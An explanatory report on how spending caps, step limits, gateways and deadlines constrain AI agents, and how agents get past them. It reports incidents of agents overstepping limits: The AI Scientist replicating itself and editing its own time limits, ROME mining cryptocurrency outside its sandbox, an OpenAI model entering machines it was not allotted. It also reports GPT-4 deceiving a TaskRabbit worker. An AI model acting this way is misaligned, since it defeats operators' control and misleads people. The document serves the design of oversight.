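In a trial using Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The program reserved about 1.04 cents for each task, although the average task cost about 0.18 cents. It allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, then refused the other 18 because too little remained to reserve for another. The unspent money would have covered about five more tasks at the average cost.

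Reserving more than a call's true cost restricts an agent more when its subagents work in parallel. If each reservation is six times the true cost, a cap that could cover 12 simultaneous calls admits only two. If the cap is smaller than the reservation for one call, the agent can't make any calls, however little the task would have cost.

### When the estimate is too low

Khan proves that spending stays within the cap, provided that four conditions outside the program's control hold. The estimate must never fall below the number of prompt tokens the provider bills. The provider must respect the limit on reply length and must not report a charge smaller than the one it makes. Prices must not change during the run.

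The condition on reply length matters most for current agents. Providers often hide some or all of a reasoning model's chain of thought but bill for every token of it. According to Khan, the limit on reply length doesn't bound these hidden tokens for OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's models with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's thinking models. A call with a reply limit of 4,000 tokens could therefore be billed for 4,000 tokens of answer and 20,000 of reasoning. At $25 per million tokens, the reservation would cover 10 cents of output, but the output would cost 60 cents.

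Khan concludes that operators of reasoning models should rely first on the provider's own settings for limiting reasoning and use the outside cap as a backup. Reserving a fixed extra amount for reasoning can work, but Khan reports that first attempts were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Where a provider offers a combined limit on reasoning and answer, the program can base its reservation on that limit, which restores the guarantee for that call.

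The program may also undercount token use if a user cancels a reply halfway, because the message that reports the usage may never arrive. A safer program would count the full reservation as spent whenever the report is missing.

### Ethereum's gas

Reserving and settling is older than language-model agents. The computers in the network of Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, all run programs submitted by strangers. No method can tell for every program whether it will finish, so the network can't screen out endless loops by inspecting the code. Instead, it charges for each instruction in a unit called gas. An addition costs 3 units, and storing data costs thousands.

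The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and pays for all of it in advance. Before each instruction, the system checks that enough gas remains. The network refunds any gas left when the program finishes. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network undoes its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas used. A program that calls another can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so it keeps some to finish its own work, much as with Ye and Tan's reserve. The called programs run one after another, so two of them can't read the same balance at once.

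Gas use cannot overshoot its cap, because the price of each instruction is fixed before it runs. Khan identifies this as the main difference from language-model agents, whose cost an outside company calculates afterwards from its own token counts and prices. Fixed prices can still fail to reflect the load on the network. In 2016, attackers slowed Ethereum by filling transactions with instructions priced far below the work they caused, and its developers had to raise those prices.

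When a program runs out of gas, Ethereum stops it and can undo its changes, because they are all records on the network. But an operator who stops an agent halfway can't recall the emails it has sent.

### Who could get around the cap

A cap can sit at several points between the agent and the resources it uses, and its position determines which people or programs can avoid it.

| Where the cap sits | How it stops the agent | Who could get around it |
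|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The program that runs the loop refuses to make the next call | A developer who adds a call without the check, or an agent that can edit the code |
| A gateway, through which all requests to models pass | The gateway refuses to forward requests | Anyone, including the agent, with another key and a direct connection to a provider |
| The model provider | The provider refuses requests or suspends access | The account's administrators, or anyone with an account at another provider |
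| The operating system | The system slows or ends the agent's processes | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, or an agent that moves its work to another machine |
| The payment network | The payment service declines the charge | Anyone with a second wallet or card |

A cap is hard to avoid when whoever enforces it controls something that the agent needs and can't get elsewhere. A gateway can enforce a cap well if it holds the only key to the model, but an agent that can read a copy of the key from a file may be able to bypass the gateway. An operating-system limit controls local processing well, but it has no effect on most of a language-model agent's computation, which happens on the provider's machines.

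The provider's cap is the hardest for an agent to defeat, but it is coarse. Khan points out that an account-wide limit can't divide money among the agents in one session, and that no provider can limit spending at its competitors. Payment services have a similar gap. ATXP, for example, declines further requests when the agent's wallet is empty but can't stop a request already under way from overspending. Khan therefore recommends using the provider's cap as an outer limit, with a finer cap for each agent inside it. If an inner cap fails through an error or a deliberate act, the outer one still limits the loss, though at a larger amount.

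### The delay before a stop takes effect

Reserving budget before each call removes the need to stop the agent quickly. Other caps work by detecting that use has crossed a limit and then ordering the agent to halt, and the agent keeps using resources in the meantime. The extra overshoot is the rate of use multiplied by the total delay, including the time the meter takes to report and the time the order takes to reach the agent.

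For the second part, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, built for safety and security stops rather than budgets, that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt is part of the safeguards for research and deployment that the company set out in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), when a job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if someone has stopped the job. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which can be up to 35 seconds out of date. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

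A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, which cost about 9 cents at $25 per million tokens. A thousand models running in parallel produce 3.5 million tokens in that time, which cost $87.50. If the job takes 35 seconds to stop, an operator who wants to hold it to $1,000 would have to order the stop when spending reaches about $912.

The delay also has to account for failures of the meter or the control system. If an enforcement program lets calls through when it can't read the balance, its delay is in effect unlimited. OpenAI's system instead refuses all requests from the jobs it covers if it fails or somebody switches it off. This is safer, but a fault in that system then halts every job that depends on it.

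Actions are harder to account for than tokens. An agent can run several commands in 35 seconds, and stopping the model doesn't stop a command it has already started or a job it has launched on a rented server.

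## Step limits, timeouts and spending caps in today's agent products

Most developers build agents with a framework, ready-made code that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, or pay a company to run the agent for them. The framework or service determines which limits they can set, what each limit counts and what happens when the agent reaches it. The model provider and the cloud company may also set limits on the customer's whole account.

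### Limits in the main frameworks

The table below covers three widely used frameworks and Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent on its own servers. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes what happens when LangGraph reaches its limit, and another LangChain page gives the default limit. OpenAI explains the loop in its Agents SDK (software development kit), and the default limit comes from Tessl's copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0, from 2025. Anthropic documents the limits in its Claude Agent SDK, and its *Session budgets* covers Claude Managed Agents.

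| Product | Setting | Default | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | `recursion_limit` | 25 | Supersteps (rounds of work in the agent's graph) | The run ends with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `max_turns` | 10 | Steps, including those of an agent that takes over the conversation | The run ends with an error |
| Claude Agent SDK | `max_turns` | None | Steps, including the final reply | The run ends with an error result, and the developer can resume the session |
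| Claude Agent SDK | `max_budget_usd` | None | The price of the tokens used, including by subagents | The run ends with an error result, and background subagents stop |
| Claude Managed Agents | `budget` | None | The list price of tokens, web searches and running time, for all parts of the session | The session pauses until the operator changes or removes the cap |

LangGraph counts supersteps. LangChain represents an agent as a graph, in which nodes do the work and edges determine which node runs next. A superstep is one round in which every ready node runs, so nodes that run in parallel share a single superstep. Usually one node calls the model and another runs the tools. Anthropic's example agent, which fixed a bug in three rounds of tool calls and then reported back, uses four turns in either company's SDK but would use seven supersteps in LangGraph.

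LangGraph's default limit of 25 supersteps allows 12 rounds of tool calls and a final reply, while OpenAI's limit of 10 turns allows nine rounds and a reply. Neither limit restricts computation very tightly. A graph that calls ten models in parallel in every superstep could make 250 model calls before reaching LangGraph's limit.

Turn and spending limits also apply over different spans. In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer can keep sending messages to a running agent. If the agent reaches its turn limit while a message is waiting, the SDK starts a new turn for that message and restarts the count, so a limit of 20 turns allows up to 100 turns across five messages. The dollar total carries over between messages, but a command that clears the conversation resets it.

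None of these settings is a time limit, although running time does count towards a Managed Agents budget, at 8 cents an hour. At that rate, running time alone would use up a $1.25 cap in just under 16 hours. Each Codex timeout applies to a single command, so a hundred nine-minute commands could take 15 hours in total without exceeding a ten-minute timeout. A developer who wants an OpenAI agent to stop after an hour can connect a timer to the signal that cancels a run.

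### What is left when the limit stops the work

Stopping an agent with an error is clear, but it can lose work the agent has already done. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* on LangChain's forum, nirgi wanted to stop an agent just before it reached the limit because the error did not appear to return partial results. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the same problem. The user caught the error and tried one more step, but got the same error. These are single users' reports, and developers can avoid the loss by saving results along the way. OpenAI's JavaScript SDK also lets developers supply a handler for the turn-limit error.

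The CrewAI framework has traditionally asked an agent for its best answer when the agent reaches its iteration limit. The user gets an answer, but the agent may present unfinished work as finished.

Anthropic's Managed Agents handles spending caps best for long tasks. When a session reaches its budget, Anthropic keeps the history and files. The session still accepts results from tools that were already running but rejects requests for new work. If the operator raises the cap, the agent continues from where it paused. The session also reports whether it stopped because the agent finished or the budget ran out, which Anthropic demonstrates in a worked example with a 10-cent cap.

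LangChain describes its step limit as a way to prevent infinite loops. Its troubleshooting advice is to look for a cycle in the program or, if the task really is complex, to pass a higher limit, such as 1,000. The *Changelog* for the Claude Agent SDK gives "helping prevent unexpected costs" as the purpose of the dollar cap.

These purposes favour limits that good runs never reach. One component of LangChain's software rejects any limit below 25, because a smaller one would break otherwise valid runs, and uses another setting or the default instead. An operator who set a limit of five steps as a precaution would therefore get a larger one. This makes sense for a limit meant to catch programming errors, but it would be a serious fault in one meant to restrict what an agent can do.

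### How exact the dollar caps are

Spending can exceed both of Anthropic's dollar caps, because neither reserves a call's maximum possible cost in advance. The Claude Agent SDK adds up the price of each response after it arrives. The response that crosses the cap still finishes, and subagents already running can spend more before they stop.

Managed Agents checks a session's total spending before each request to the model but lets requests in progress finish, so a session can exceed its cap. Anthropic gives the example of a session capped at 50 cents that pauses at 53. A session can have several threads, each an agent working on part of the task, that share one budget. The session can overspend by as much as one request per thread. If 20 threads each have a 17-cent request in progress when the session reaches a $1 cap, it could overspend by up to $3.40.

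The cap also counts usage at public prices, so a company with a 20% discount on everything would reach a $10 cap after spending $8. If the session starts using a model with no public price, Anthropic can no longer measure the cost and may pause the session as if it had reached its budget.

An operator can also attach a budget to a deployment, a saved configuration that starts sessions repeatedly. The budget applies to each session separately, so a $20 budget on a deployment that starts one session a day allows up to $600 of spending in a 30-day month.

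Where the agent runs determines who enforces the cap. OpenAI's SDK runs inside the customer's own application, so an agent that could edit the application's code might remove the SDK's limit. OpenAI also offers a hosted service that runs the agent, which would have to get around OpenAI's own controls to remove a limit there.

### Quotas at a gateway

A company with many agents can set limits for all of them at a gateway. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, shows how to do this in Microsoft Azure for an agent that makes nine model calls to answer each customer-support ticket. Bertram limits the agent to 20,000 tokens a minute and 4 million a day, enough for about 208 tickets.

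The per-minute limit slows a runaway loop, but 20,000 tokens a minute still adds up to 28.8 million a day, about seven times the daily quota. When an agent exceeds the per-minute limit, the gateway refuses its requests until the next minute. When it exceeds the daily quota, the gateway refuses them until the next day, even if the program keeps retrying.

Bertram points out two gaps in the quota system. The gateway counts separately in each region, so an agent with access to two regions has two quotas. In the simplest setup, the gateway also identifies each agent by a label that the caller supplies, so a program can get a full quota by changing its label. Bertram recommends using an identity from the caller's login credentials instead.

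### Alerts and caps on whole accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic have long capped monthly spending on business accounts that use their models, and they raise the cap as a customer pays more over time. The cap covers all of a customer's usage, so it is much too large to serve as a budget for one task.

Cloud companies have mostly offered alerts, which are soft limits. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also lets customers attach automatic actions to a budget, such as blocking further use, but these depend on billing data that arrives late. According to engineers in a discussion reported by InfoQ (2026), AWS logs a request to start a server or call a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. Someone with a stolen key could use the account for hours before a budget action took effect, long enough to run up a $14,000 bill at the prices AWS charges for Claude models.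 The engineers therefore recommended watching the request log and keeping the budget as a last resort.

The software developer Simon Willison argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) that spending alerts are not enough. He writes that agents make it very easy to start services that charge by use, so someone who is sent a warning at midnight may wake up to thousands of dollars in charges. He wants every such service to have a hard cap by default, with a clearly worded checkbox for customers who would rather accept the risk of a large bill.

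Willison also raises the main objection, that businesses don't want their applications to fail because a budget ran out. He expects that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000, but he cites no survey, and preferences probably differ between customers. A student's side project can go offline with little harm, but a shop that can't take orders for the rest of the month could lose far more than $10,000. A hard cap also lets an attacker shut down a service by generating enough traffic to use up its budget. Willison's checkbox deals with much of this, because a business that needs constant service can deliberately remove the cap. The objection is weaker for an agent working on a task, since a paused agent can usually continue later.

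In July 2026, Google Cloud introduced Spend Caps, which let a customer set a monthly maximum for particular services within a project. AWS announced spending limits on 16 September, and it pauses a project for that month when the project reaches its limit. In October, Willison noted that AWS was still releasing the feature to a limited number of customers.

Both caps are monthly, but an agent can spend a month's allowance in an afternoon. If a company normally spends $80,000 a month and sets a cap of $120,000 to allow for busy periods, a runaway agent could spend at least $40,000 before the cap stopped it.

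### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

A case in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, shows how quickly an agent can overspend. Pogorelec (2026) also covers it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The fullest account is *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* by Alfred Churchill (2026), whose company operates agents. According to Churchill, a global financial-services company had assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. Instead of stopping or asking a person, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

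The figures work out to an average of about $3.30 per call and more than $830 a minute. If every call had been a step in a single run, OpenAI's default limit of 10 turns would have stopped the agent after about $33. If each retry had started a new run, the count would have restarted each time and the limit might never have taken effect. A gateway limit of ten calls a minute would have allowed at most 600 calls in the hour, costing about $2,000.

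An alert would have been much less useful. Even if it had arrived the instant spending reached $5,000 and someone had stopped the agent 15 minutes later, the company would have lost a further $12,500. In fact, because billing data was a day behind, the alert would have arrived long after the loop was over.

Churchill recommends that the system check limits on spending and call rate before each paid action, and that the agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. But the agent had direct permission to change the company's billing databases. Changing a record costs almost nothing, so the agent could have disrupted transactions well before it reached any reasonable spending cap. To prevent this, Churchill recommends narrowing the agent's permissions so that it can propose a correction but a person or a second check has to apply it. That would have protected the records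 even without a cap.

Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, described a smaller case to Fortune (2026), in which his agent spent $1,000 over one weekend. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent drew on a prepaid balance that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it reached zero. A prepaid balance is normally a hard cap on spending, but not when it refills automatically.

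Churchill adds that even a working cap applies equally to $1,000 of progress and $1,000 spent going in circles. His company has other models check each job as it runs and ends those that are getting no closer to finishing. He gives no figures for how often this stops a job that would have succeeded, which is the main risk of the method.

### Agents that buy things

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots can buy things for their users. The dollar caps in the frameworks don't count these purchases, so the purchases need their own limits.

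A developer using the Claude Agent SDK can control purchases by requiring a person's approval before the agent uses a tool, or by writing a hook, a piece of code that runs before each tool call and can reject it. A hook could refuse any payment above $50, for example, but the agent could still make twenty purchases of $49, or $980 in all. To limit total spending, the hook would have to keep a running total and check it before each payment.

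A person can also approve an agent's request after the budget has run out. A Managed Agents session that has reached its cap still accepts an answer to a pending request, because the answer settles work already in progress. For example, a person could approve a pending purchase while the session is paused.

Payment companies have begun to build limits into the payment itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. A user who is present signs for the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance that the agent's purchases must meet, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a similar design the same month, in which the agent receives a payment credential limited to one merchant, a maximum amount and a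 set period.

A mandate controls purchases better than a limit on tokens or steps, because it restricts spending directly and the payment system can reject a charge that breaks it. It offers less protection against a bad purchase within the limit. An agent with a mandate to spend up to $200 on a train ticket could buy one for the wrong day. The mandate also applies only to payments that use it. If the user has connected a shop account with a saved card, the agent may be able to order there without a mandate.

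## What counts as the system's computation and resources

A budget limits only the use that it measures. Suppose an operator caps an agent's token spending at $10. The agent writes 50,000 tokens, which cost $0.75 at an illustrative price of $15 per million. One of its commands starts a 24-hour job on eight rented graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI). At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the job costs 8 × 24 × $2.50 = $480. The cap has applied to less than 0.2% of the total spending, and the agent still has over 90% of its allowance. A $10 cap on tokens and GPU time combined would have stopped the job after about 28 minutes.

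Model inference can be a small part of what a real project costs. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and 104 hours to improve a small open language model. The agents' own inference cost $1,074, while the GPU time cost about $10,800 at a rental price of $3.49 an hour, so counting only tokens would have captured 9% of the total. The agents were waiting for jobs to finish 87% of the time, and they used no tokens while they waited.

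### Work that happens elsewhere

Agents most often get work done outside their own model by using tools. On tasks that need GPUs, *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, sets separate limits on GPU time for the agent's experiments and for scoring its submissions. It also limits how many submissions the agent may score during development, because the agent could otherwise use the scoring machines for uncounted computation.

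Some jobs also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. In Zhou and colleagues' system, a job belongs to the surrounding software and continues if the agent's session ends, which is sensible when training takes hours. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that designed image-recognition models for about ten weeks on a shared computing cluster. The agent ended its turn as soon as it submitted a job, and the longest job ran for about six days. A cap that only blocked further calls to the model would have left that job running.

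Subagents are easier to account for than stored results, because the program that starts them can count their calls against the same budget or shares of it. Zhou and colleagues' agents trained on public data that other organizations had often produced with stronger models, and nobody counted that earlier computation toward the project. The agents also copied saved models from one another 57 times. After the first 21 hours, every new best model combined the training of several agents, so the GPU-hours of the agent that produced it would have understated the computation behind it. An agent can similarly get around a per-session cap by saving its notes and continuing in a new session.

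An agent can also get people to do work. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, solved a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and relayed the messages, but the model chose to tell the worker that it had a vision impairment. A hired worker's fee would appear on a bill, but if an agent persuades ten colleagues to spend an hour each checking its work, ordinary metering does not record those ten hours of labour.

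### One resource, several meters

After an operator decides to count a resource, the measured amount still depends on the counting rule. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), which tests agents on building systems that turn business questions into database queries, states its rule. In one test, the agent had a budget of 43,199 GPU-seconds, one second short of 12 hours on a single GPU. All the time the agent had a GPU reserved counted toward the budget, including loading, failed attempts and shutting down. Work on CPUs and time spent waiting without a reservation did not count. An agent that reserved three GPUs at once would therefore use up the budget in about four hours.

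Counting reserved time charges the agent for waste. *ComputeWise* (2026) compares runs in which agents held four GPUs for between 1.74 and 3.68 hours. In the slowest run, all four GPUs stood empty for two hours while the agent prepared data slowly on an ordinary processor. At $2.50 an hour, the fastest run cost $17.40 and the slowest $36.80, a difference that no token count would show. (The researchers picked tasks on which agents wasted GPU time, so the gap is not typical.)

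Reserved time is the right measure for a cap meant to limit a bill or leave machines free for other people, while time in use is closer to the right measure for a cap on how much a system can compute. The two can differ a good deal even in a well-run project. In Zhou and colleagues' project, jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75%.

Token counts have the same ambiguity on a larger scale, because at each call the model rereads earlier text that the provider has stored. Zhou and colleagues' agents read 4.5 billion tokens from storage and wrote 29.8 million to it. A cap of 100 million input tokens would have stopped the project about 2% of the way through if every read of stored text counted toward it, but the project would never have reached the cap if only newly stored text counted.

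### The second optimizer

Alignment researchers care how a system's computation is counted more because of what a limit on it is supposed to achieve than because of the cost. Taylor and colleagues hoped to tune a system until its results were just good enough, which works only if the system does its own computing. Following an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, they expected capable agents to seek more computing power by default. They wanted a general method for removing such incentives but knew of none that met all their requirements.

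The effort model shows how strong the incentive can be. On the task worth 100 points with slow returns, an agent that loses 1 point per unit of its own effort stops at about 12 units. With a different option available, the agent could spend 5 units to launch a helper that uses 100,000 units and whose objective does not penalize effort.

| | Agent works alone | Agent launches a helper |
|---|---|---|
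| Effort on the agent's meter | 12 units | 5 units |
| Effort actually used | 12 units | 100,005 units |
| Chance of success | 86% | 99.998% |
| Agent's average score | 74 | 95 |

The agent scores higher by launching the helper, and its own measured computation falls. A cap of 20 units on that computation wouldn't prevent this, because the launch uses only 5. If the helper's computation also counted against the agent, the penalty would be about 100,000 points, and the agent would go back to working alone.

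Arbital's entry on mild optimization compares an agent that builds another optimizer with a very clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI because that is less trouble than doing the job. The entry asks that the optimizing done by anything an agent creates, even as a side effect, count against the agent's own total. By that standard, a helper that optimizes no harder than its maker could be acceptable. The entry also notes that the boundary of what counts as an optimizer is blurred, since even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target. A compute budget avoids some of this difficulty because it only has to measure processing, and a thermostat does almost none.

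Arbital describes the quantilizer as more promising than the satisficer, which may delegate its task to a maximizer. The quantilizer, designed by Jessica Taylor, is an agent that chooses at random among, say, the best 1% of its possible actions, as weighted by some reference distribution. This makes any action at most a hundred times as likely as it was in the reference distribution. If launching an unlimited helper has a reference probability of one in a million, the probability that the quantilizer does so is at most one in 10,000. But present agents launch helpers as ordinary behaviour, and if the reference probability is one in a hundred, the limit is 100%, which is no restriction.

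Learning systems have handed work to a second system without planning to. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that researchers trained to command small teams in the video game StarCraft II. Rewards rose as expected, but the agents had only learned to run out of the area where they had control, after which the game's fairly competent built-in AI took over and fought for them. Zhou and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were instructed to build a second system, and they raised a small model's average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3. The small model remained far weaker than the agents that trained it, so for now an agent that needs more optimization would do better to start another copy of a strong model.

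### Three ways to draw the boundary

An operator needs a rule for deciding which computation and resources count as the system's. The rule could count whatever the system controls, whatever it causes, or only what passes through channels the operator has granted.

| Case | Count what the agent controls | Count what the agent causes | Count granted channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job on rented GPUs | Counts | Counts | Counts, if the rental account has a meter |
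| The same job after the session ends | May drop out | Counts | Counts, if the meter keeps running |
| Helper that no longer takes orders | Drops out | Counts, with no clear end | Counts only what it uses through granted channels |
| Result saved from an earlier session | Drops out | Drops out, as the work was already done | Drops out |
| Colleague persuaded to spend an hour | Drops out | Counts, if the colleague would not have done it anyway | Drops out |
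| Work on a machine the operator never allotted | Counts, if anyone notices | Counts, if anyone notices | Drops out |

Counting what an agent controls works well for subagents, because an operator can list the processes that the agent can direct or stop. But an agent can lower its count by giving up control, as the StarCraft agents did to win. This method can also count too much, since an agent with administrator rights over 500 servers controls all of them, even if it uses only one.

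Causation covers the most cases but is the hardest to measure, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the agent. It can also give perverse results. If two agents request the same $480 job and the cluster runs it once, the job would still have run if either agent had not requested it, so neither caused it and neither is charged. An agent that cancelled somebody else's $480 job would seem to earn $480 of extra allowance. An agent's effects also have no natural end. If a company spends a year building what an agent's report recommends, the rule would charge that year to the agent.

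Of the three, only granted channels can be checked by a program before the resource is used. The operator lists the permitted routes to models, machines and money, meters each one and blocks the rest. A program that reserves the maximum cost of each model call can do the same for a job. It would have to reserve $480 to launch the 24-hour job, so it would refuse under a $10 cap.

This rule needs a reliable way to tell which agent is using a channel. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' use of Harvard's research computing cluster in July 2026. People and their agents shared the same accounts, so the researchers labelled a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program. Users who ran agents were 19.5% of the total but accounted for 42.7% of the GPU-hours. For limits on how fast agents may query shared storage, the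 researchers concluded that neither the process nor the account was the right unit, because each tool call starts a new process and one user may run several agents. An identity for each task, which the agent carries into every job it submits, would fit a task budget better.

The rule also doesn't count the resources used on the other side of a channel. If a tool charges a flat one cent per call, the meter records one cent whether the tool adds two numbers or trains a model. The rule also leaves out work done by people and any resources the system reaches through a route the operator forgot to block.

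An operator can still use each rule for a different purpose. The granted-channels rule is the practical basis for a hard cap. The control rule identifies what to shut down when the budget runs out, including jobs that would otherwise keep running. The causation rule helps a person later review what the agent set in motion and decide whether the next budget should be smaller.

### Agents that earn money

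Income complicates any dollar budget, because an agent that sells things can refill it. Gross spending is everything the agent pays out. Net spending is gross spending minus income. Holdings are the money and property the agent has at a given moment.

Suppose an agent starts with $100, buys goods, sells them for 50% more, and spends all the proceeds on the next purchase. After ten rounds it has spent $11,333 in total and holds $5,767. Its net spending peaks at $100 after each purchase, because sales fund everything beyond the original $100. The table compares limits of $100 on each quantity.

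| Limit of $100 on | Effect on the agent | Paid out after ten rounds | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net spending | None | $11,333 | $5,767 |
| Gross spending | Stops after one purchase | $100 | $150 |
| Holdings | Hands over $50 after every sale | $1,000 | $100 |
| Gross spending and holdings | Stops after one purchase and hands over $50 | $100 | $100 |

A net limit keeps the operator from losing more than $100, but it doesn't restrict how much the agent does or how much it comes to own. A limit on holdings stops the agent from accumulating wealth but not from passing large sums through its account. It also barely applies to machines the agent rents for an hour and returns, and it doesn't cover property the agent puts in someone else's name.

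A gross limit is the closest match to a bounded task. Its main drawback is that it counts refunded purchases as spending. An agent that books a refundable $90 room and cancels it has $10 left under a strict gross limit of $100. The operator can fix this by crediting refunds of the agent's own purchases and sending all other income to an account the agent can't spend from. An agent that runs a shop will reach a gross limit quickly if business is good, and the operator then has to approve more spending. That interrupts the work, but it also means a person looks at the business before it grows.

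### Agents that went past their allotment

Developers have reported several cases of agents using more resources than their operators intended. These reports show which limits failed, but they are poor evidence of how often limits fail, because unnoticed cases go unreported.

The best-known early example is *The AI Scientist*, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that one run started copies of itself until a person had to step in, and another filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved models. In neither case did a hard cap stop the growth in time. When some experiments exceeded their time limits, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Editing experiment code was its ordinary job, so this is weak evidence that it was trying to escape control.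 But a time limit that an agent can edit is only a soft limit. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a sounder arrangement for agents that run psychology-style studies with human participants. The coding agent sets its own timeout, but only up to a ceiling fixed from outside, and storage also has hard limits.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent model called ROME, says that a cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers matched the alerts to their records and found that the agent had caused the traffic while calling tools and running code. It had also diverted some of its allotted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, which was not part of any task. The sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent, had failed. A cap on GPU-hours would not have caught the mining, because those GPU-hours were within the allotment. Mining also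 turns computing time into money, so anyone who budgets the two separately would have to check whether the system is using one to increase the other.

A system can have access to more machines than it was allotted for its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that found one of its machines missing. Nothing confined it to the machines for its own task, and without a good reason it entered other running machines that belonged to the same user. It also tried to enter machines belonging to other employees, but failed. This happened while OpenAI was replaying earlier tasks to test new safeguards. The safeguards missed the incident, and OpenAI rated its severity as low.

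Users of Harvard's cluster are supposed to run long computations through a scheduler, which reserves machines and tracks their use. Zheng and colleagues found agents computing directly on the shared machines meant for logging in and preparing work, where the scheduler doesn't count the computation. They also found agents running full-scale jobs in the queue meant for short tests. Safdar and Saadeldin forbade their agent in writing to train models on the login machine, but a written ban is only a soft limit unless the machine enforces it.

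## Deadlines and the end of an episode

Time is easier to count than computation or money, but a deadline can mean three different things. Suppose a system has until 1 pm. Under a shutdown deadline, the operator switches the system off at 1 pm. Under a goal deadline, the system's objective depends only on what happens before 1 pm. Under a training deadline, developers trained the system on the total reward from a limited period, called an episode, and ignored any later rewards.

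The table imagines three versions of Mickey's cauldron-filling broom, each with only one kind of deadline.

| Deadline | The broom | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown only | It wants the cauldron to stay full for ever, and Mickey switches it off at 1 pm | Before 1 pm, it has a reason to build a second broom or disable the switch |
| Goal only | It wants the cauldron to be full at 1 pm, and nobody switches it off | At 2 pm it is still running, and its goal favours no action over any other |
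| Training only | It practised in one-hour exercises that rewarded a full cauldron, and it came to want full cauldrons in general | It may go on filling cauldrons for years |

The broom with only a goal deadline ignores what its actions do after 1 pm. Suppose that carrying buckets gives a 98% chance of a full cauldron at 1 pm, and that breaching a dam upstream gives a 99% chance but floods the valley at 2 pm. The broom breaches the dam because that plan has the higher chance of success. If both plans gave 98%, they would rank equally, and the choice would depend on which one the broom considered first.

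This indifference also has a benefit, because the broom gains nothing from money or allies that would become useful only after 1 pm and has no reason to resist a shutdown at 1:05 pm. Some researchers have tried to use this property to build safe systems. The property requires the agent to place no value on the time after the deadline, and in a system that learns from reward, whether the agent does so can depend on one line of code.

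### What the last step is worth

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many methods estimate the value of each state, the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the method moves its estimate towards a target: the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state.

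At a time limit, the programmer has to decide whether a next state exists. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two options. If the limit is part of the task, the target is

y = r,

where r is the last reward. If the task could have continued and the limit only interrupted practice, the target is

y = r + γ v(s′),

where v(s′) is the estimated value of the state in which the interruption left the agent.

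If a task with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 continued forever, its value would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value at the last step is 1 if the programmer treats that step as a true ending, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 if the programmer treats it as an interruption. With a true ending, the value also falls as the end approaches, from 8.8 with 20 steps left to 4.1 with five left, whereas with an interruption it stays at 10 throughout.

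A small problem from Pardo and colleagues shows how this changes behaviour. The agent starts in a safe place, where it earns nothing. It can jump once, which earns 1 point but lands it in a trap that takes away 1 point at every later step. Suppose it has one step left and γ is again 0.9. If the episode truly ends at the deadline, jumping is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, so the agent jumps. If the deadline only interrupts the episode, the trap is worth −10 and jumping is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so the agent stays. The first agent, like the broom that breaches the dam, jumps because its return leaves out everything after the deadline.

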